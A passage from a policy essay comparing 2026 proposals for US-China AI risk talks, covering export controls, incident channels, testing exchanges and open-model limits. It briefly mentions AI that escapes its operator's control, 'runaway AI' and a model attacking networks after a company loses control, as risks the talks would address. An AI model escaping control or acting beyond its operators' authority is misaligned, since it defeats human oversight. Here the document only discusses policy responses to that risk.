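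Chinese companies might also skip safety work to catch up. Anthropic argues that a close race is worse in this respect, because companies on both sides hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would take pressure off American companies, but its effect on Chinese ones is less clear. They might stop trying to catch up and concentrate on useful products, as the "fast follow" strategy suggests, or a government that feared permanent inferiority might push them harder. Aschenbrenner worries about a version of this, in which China steals an American model and then races ahead with less caution than the United States.

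Talks could weaken a rival's reasons for sabotage, though they would not remove them. American officials could explain what a large training run is for, or warn Beijing of an accident before it looks like an attack. Beijing might not believe them, particularly if the first conversation took place during a crisis.

### Bargaining from a lead

Leverage is the strongest argument for getting further ahead before negotiating. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to deter aggression, attract allies and give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. A government with little to fear from American AI has little reason to make concessions in exchange for restraint. If the lead will grow, the United States should get better terms by waiting.

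But leverage is useful only if Washington uses it to negotiate. McGuire's plan leads to an agreement in which the United States accepts at least modest limits on its own AI, because those limits would persuade China to negotiate. Someone who opposes talks because they fear pressure to slow down should dislike this outcome, even though the United States would reach it from a position of strength. The agreement would also need enforcement. McGuire relies on superior American models to detect cheating, but he doesn't explain how they would monitor activity inside a Chinese data centre.

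A different weakness in Aschenbrenner's offer is that the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs just when it had become strong enough to break the promise safely. Elsewhere in the same chapter he writes of "the terrible temptation to use this power", which he believes anyone would find hard to resist. Chinese leaders would think the same, and would have more reason to trust a promise made earlier, while they could still do something about a breach.

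He cites nuclear weapons as proof that his approach works, because the United States offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build bombs. This worked with many countries that had no bomb. But the United States drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, after the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended and each could destroy the other. China's position is more like the Soviet Union's than like that of the countries that gave up their nuclear ambitions, so the example supports negotiating with the main rival before asking others to accept the rules.

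Some researchers don't think the United States should aim for a lead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants those companies to reach comparable levels so that nobody builds an overwhelming lead. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one of his safeguards, in which each country would put new data centres where its rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed. For example, the United States might build its centres in Mongolia, and China might build its centres in Canada.

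This plan addresses the fear that makes a trailing country dangerous, but it would require the United States to give up its lead in exchange for inspections that nobody has yet made to work. If the inspections failed, the two countries would be in the close race that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both consider the most dangerous outcome. For now, the lead is a better safeguard than such an agreement, but it doesn't replace an emergency line or talks about testing, which would barely reduce it.

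## Proposals for talks limited to shared risks

Even talks that leave the American lead intact could cause the other harms that critics of engagement name. Five plans from 2026 would limit talks to dangers that threaten both countries, and most keep the riskiest subjects off the agenda. By contrast, the financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby would relax chip controls in exchange for China's help in stopping dangerous AI from spreading, the kind of bargain that race-to-win advocates fear.

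### Parallel safety work

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do it better. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the plan would not depend on them. Specialists would compare ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape its operator's control, and warn each other about emerging threats. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects and leave the rest to unofficial "Track II" meetings.

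The talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Sheehan expects that without that information, leaders on both sides will assume their rival is racing recklessly. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes the same case in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times. She cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year.

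Sheehan thinks Americans can often tell during a dialogue whether Chinese officials have thought seriously about a danger, so they don't have to take the officials at their word. This is a reasonable way to judge what Chinese delegates understand, but a less useful way to judge their influence, since a well-informed delegate may have no say over what Chinese companies release.

Some tests for a dangerous ability also help a developer build it, so Sheehan would weigh the two effects of each technique. If it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure either effect so exactly, but the example gives an idea of the stakes. At McGuire's rate of one doubling in capability every four months, a 2 percent gain is worth about three and a half days of progress:

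4 months × log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.11 months

If the effects of twenty such techniques compounded, they would be worth more than two months, or over a quarter of an eight-month lead. American officials would therefore need to track the combined effect as well as judge each technique separately.

Sheehan is strictest about export controls on chips. He thinks China would do safety work half-heartedly if it did it only as a concession, and that "we should walk away" if looser controls are all that Chinese officials want.

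MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings recommend a similar exchange and define its limits in more detail. Their opening agenda covers cyber attacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Government experts would meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards, including ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. They might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. The talks would produce a common understanding of a short list of risks, without a treaty or even shared norms. The two sides could discuss red lines and limits on releasing models later, after they had built some trust.

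MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude three subjects from the talks. Neither government would bargain over export controls, China would not ask for access to restricted American models such as Mythos, and the United States would not press China to stop releasing open models. The last exclusion restrains Washington, so it should make the other two easier for Beijing to accept. But it also has a serious drawback, because only Beijing can prevent a dangerous Chinese release. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make open models more secure, but they call this an unsolved technical problem.

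### Written warnings and a competitive floor

*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026), a TIME essay published two days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, proposes adding a crisis protocol to the exchange on testing. Julian Gewirtz, a researcher at Columbia University, and Sheehan want to avoid talks that produce only photographs and talks that fail because they seek controls neither country could verify. Like Sheehan's own plan, theirs keeps chips separate.

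Their examples of a crisis involve uncertainty about intent. An AI-guided Chinese drone might hit an American vessel, and at first nobody would know whether it was an accident. Washington might also discover that a Chinese model was attacking computer networks, without knowing whether Beijing had ordered the attack or a company had lost control.

Gewirtz and Sheehan propose that governments send the first notice in writing. Chinese decisions pass through committees and documents, so a written message gives the right bodies something to study and answer, whereas an official who answers a phone call may have no authority to respond. They admit that Beijing often closes crisis channels, or refuses to use them, when tension is highest, but a written notice would at least arrive. A week after the essay appeared, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither has said publicly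 whether first notices will be in writing.

Channels like this one are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's actions and intentions without limiting what they can build. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

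Mark Beall's plan should appeal most to race-to-win advocates. Writing for Townhall on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, he proposed a "competitive floor" under which the two governments would coordinate on only two dangers, weaponised AI and runaway AI, however the rest of the relationship was going. Above that floor, the United States would compete without restraint on models, chips and market share, and would tighten export controls. He wanted the two governments to use the summit to issue one joint sentence acknowledging shared AI risk, and to each name an official with the power to set up the coordination.

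Beall had just returned from China, where he and two colleagues spent six days discussing loss of control with researchers, officials and company representatives. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that making common cause on such risks "is not a concession". That is a fair description of the joint sentence, because it would not commit the United States to anything.

Beall's explanation of why China would agree is less consistent. He urges Trump to use his leverage over the inputs China needs to reach the frontier, mainly chips. But leverage works only if American policy depends on what China does. If the controls will tighten in any case, China cannot win relief by cooperating on AI risk, and if cooperation could win relief, then chips are part of the bargain after all. Beall's better argument is that a runaway Chinese model would endanger Beijing too, which gives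 China a reason to cooperate even without relief from the controls.

### Bishop's standing dialogue

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes a permanent "Strategic AI Dialogue" led by Bessent and He Lifeng. Bishop drafted the plan with the AI model Astra and doubts it is politically feasible. The two sides would meet for two days every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bessent and He Lifeng would attend at least two of the four meetings each year, because Bishop thinks earlier dialogues stalled in the bureaucracy because no one involved had the authority to make decisions.

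The agenda runs from nuclear command and engineered pathogens to financial stability, unemployment and crime. Besides the Treasury, Bishop lists 17 American agencies or groups of agencies that might take part, and 15 Chinese ones. He wants China's armed forces and security ministries to attend because civilian regulators could not discuss some of the gravest risks. That is a sensible reason for a long list. He adds that most agencies would attend only when their subject was on the agenda.

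Bishop's plan would still take up a lot of officials' time. He proposes at least eight subjects, and the single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024 took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. Asia Society notes that no American institution is clearly responsible for testing frontier models, let alone for talks with China about their risks. Several of Bishop's working groups would probably compete for the same few experts.

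IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* describes a smaller alternative with four tasks: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up procedures for reporting incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. It also notes that American and Chinese officials can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. Bishop's meetings would be regular but broad in scope.

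Bishop also does less than the others to separate AI risk from trade. He chooses the Treasury partly because its work touches on export and investment controls, and he wants the dialogue to connect AI risks to "the broader economic and strategic relationship". That might lead both governments to take the talks more seriously. It would also mean that officials who could offer chips in exchange for safety promises would meet every three months.

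### Mallaby's trade

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), once wrote a long essay supporting the chip controls. According to The Wire China, after visiting China he argued in The New York Times that the controls had failed and that the United States and China should strike an agreement on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. He explained his reasoning in a debate with McGuire on the CFR podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

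Mallaby estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones, and thinks the speed at which companies put AI to use may matter more than so short a gap. He also thinks the chip controls have had a hidden drawback, because a country denied chips will not help police the technology. In his view, Washington therefore had to choose in 2022 whether to treat China or the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger.

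Open models worry Mallaby most. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access, which no company could have done with a model the hackers had downloaded. An American ban on open models would achieve little if Chinese ones remained available, so he wants both governments to agree to restrict them. They would then supply AI to any country that accepted the same restriction, an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mallaby does not say which chips China would get, but he presents the chip controls as the obstacle to Chinese cooperation, so the United States would have to relax them to get an agreement.

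The limit he wants would be much easier to monitor than a slowdown in training. Companies release open models in public, so each government could see whether the other's companies were complying. Someone could still evade the ban by uploading a model anonymously, and Beijing could deny involvement. American companies could also continue to develop closed models as fast as they liked.

Easing export controls in exchange for concessions is harder to defend. If the controls have failed, China has little reason to concede anything to have them lifted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise calls the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread. If the controls do work, as Chinese companies' complaints about computing power suggest, China could take the chips and later break its promise.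 Washington could then stop further deliveries but could not recall chips already sold. Salib would use the threat of throttling China to win a mutual slowdown, which avoids easing the controls in advance but still links them to the talks.

McGuire answers Mallaby that no government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build, so China already has reason to cooperate without getting chips in return. He may underestimate how much China would have to give up. Chinese companies release most of their models openly to win users around the world, and ending that would be a much bigger sacrifice than adopting a safer test procedure. The United States would also have to change course, since Bessent said in September that the country needed more open models to counter China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

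### The plans compared

The table checks each plan's design against five of the critics' concerns. How a plan worked in practice would depend heavily on the people who ran it.

| Plan | Does it signal need? | Does it create grounds for a slowdown? | Does it occupy scarce officials? | Does it link to chips? | Does it expose private research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie: safety in parallel | Little; Americans would walk away from a chip bargain | Few; binding agreements are optional | Some, mainly testing specialists | No | Some, through testing methods |
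| Brookings: technical exchange | Little; neither side asks for concessions | Few at first, more if red lines follow | More; senior officials and experts attend together | No | More; it covers tests, safeguards and control methods |
| TIME: tests and written warnings | Little | Few | Some, including staff to handle warnings | No | Some, through tests and incident details |
| Beall: competitive floor | Least; controls tighten during talks | Few, unless "runaway AI" gets a strict definition | Least at first | Not in design, but he counts on chip leverage | Little at first |
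| Bishop: standing dialogue | Some; it seeks frequent cabinet-level meetings | Some, through negotiated understandings | Most of the plans for talks | Possibly; the same officials handle trade | Some, through joint research |
| Mallaby: joint non-proliferation | Most; Washington pays for agreement | Limits on releasing models, but not on building them | Many, to negotiate and enforce a treaty | Yes, by design | Little research, but it could transfer hardware |

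None of the five narrow plans would limit American development, but each would have American officials acknowledge that AI is dangerous, and people who want a slowdown could quote them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by recognising risks to both countries. Opponents of regulation worry about how that space would be used. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that regulations, especially those China proposes, would hold back the United States more than China, because China tends to accept an agreement's benefits while avoiding its obligations.

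A joint statement about risk would give American campaigners little they don't already have. Chinese commentators, in turn, suspect the United States. The Korea Times reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. If each government suspects the other of wanting to slow it down, both have reason to keep limits off the agenda.

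The five plans also depend on the two governments fearing the same things. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes, harmful chatbots and social unrest, and think that AI which rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. He sees this starting to change, especially in cyber security, where Mythos got Beijing's attention. The two sides may therefore take fewer subjects equally seriously than American advocates hope. Bishop's broad agenda fits Chinese concerns about jobs and crime better than Beall's does, but its breadth is also a drawback.

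### Whether the exclusions would hold

All of the narrow plans are open to the objection that Beijing does not have to respect an American list of exclusions. Even if chips are left off the agenda, a Chinese negotiator can bring them up, as the delegation did in Geneva, or postpone the next meeting until he gets a satisfactory answer.

Leaders who want something to announce make the problem worse. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Suppose the two sides have nearly finished a joint statement on testing ten days before a summit, and the Chinese side hints that it could sign sooner if the Commerce Department postponed an Entity List decision. A short delay would attract no attention, but a refusal might leave the president with nothing to announce. R Street's advice to sign nothing would prevent this trade, but officials could still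 delay the decision to protect the meeting.

Advocates can reply that agreeing to meet does not mean accepting the whole agenda. American officials can accept incident reporting, refuse to discuss chip licences and take a testing proposal home to study. They did something similar in September 2026, when they kept export controls out of the New York session and still secured the incident channel. The idea of working in parallel also suggests asking whether the United States would want to take each proposed step even if it got nothing in return. Warning Beijing about a runaway American agent meets that test, because it helps keep an accident from looking like an attack. The United States would usually not want to delay a training run on those terms, so that proposal belongs in a different negotiation.

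The reply shows that American officials can refuse, but leaves open whether they will. China can also offer incident reports only in exchange for chips, and refusing would then mean going without the reports. Sheehan accepts that loss when he says Washington should walk away. His threat is credible only if the president would rather come home with nothing than make that trade, and Trump's record is mixed. He let action on chip diversion wait for months while he courted Xi, then allowed a tough rule to come out three days before they met.

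Most of the safeguards depend on the American side alone. Only Washington can license chip sales, even if Beijing asks for them in the talks. American officials also choose which tests to describe, how many experts to send and whether to accept a definition that could halt a training run. They cannot control everything their experts say, but they can choose and brief them carefully.

The benefits depend much more on China, which has to answer warnings, report its own accidents honestly and send people who know how Chinese companies test their models. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that it might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. He could speak with authority, but his presence would make a technical meeting more political.

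A disciplined American government would risk little more than wasted time in talks limited to shared risks. An undisciplined one could give away chips in any talks, even those about soybeans. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That is a strong objection to a joint slowdown but a much weaker one to these narrow talks, because the United States can keep its own chips and test questions at home without verifying anything in China.

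Washington could also rely less on the self-control of individual officials. One way is to assign AI risk to someone with no power over trade, possibly Beall's designated counterpart, whereas Bishop's plan would leave both subjects with Bessent and He. Another way is for Congress to put chip limits into law, as some members are trying to do. Negotiators could then truthfully tell the Chinese side that they had no power to relax those limits, but the president would lose the option of trading chips for something valuable, such as Chinese restrictions on open models.
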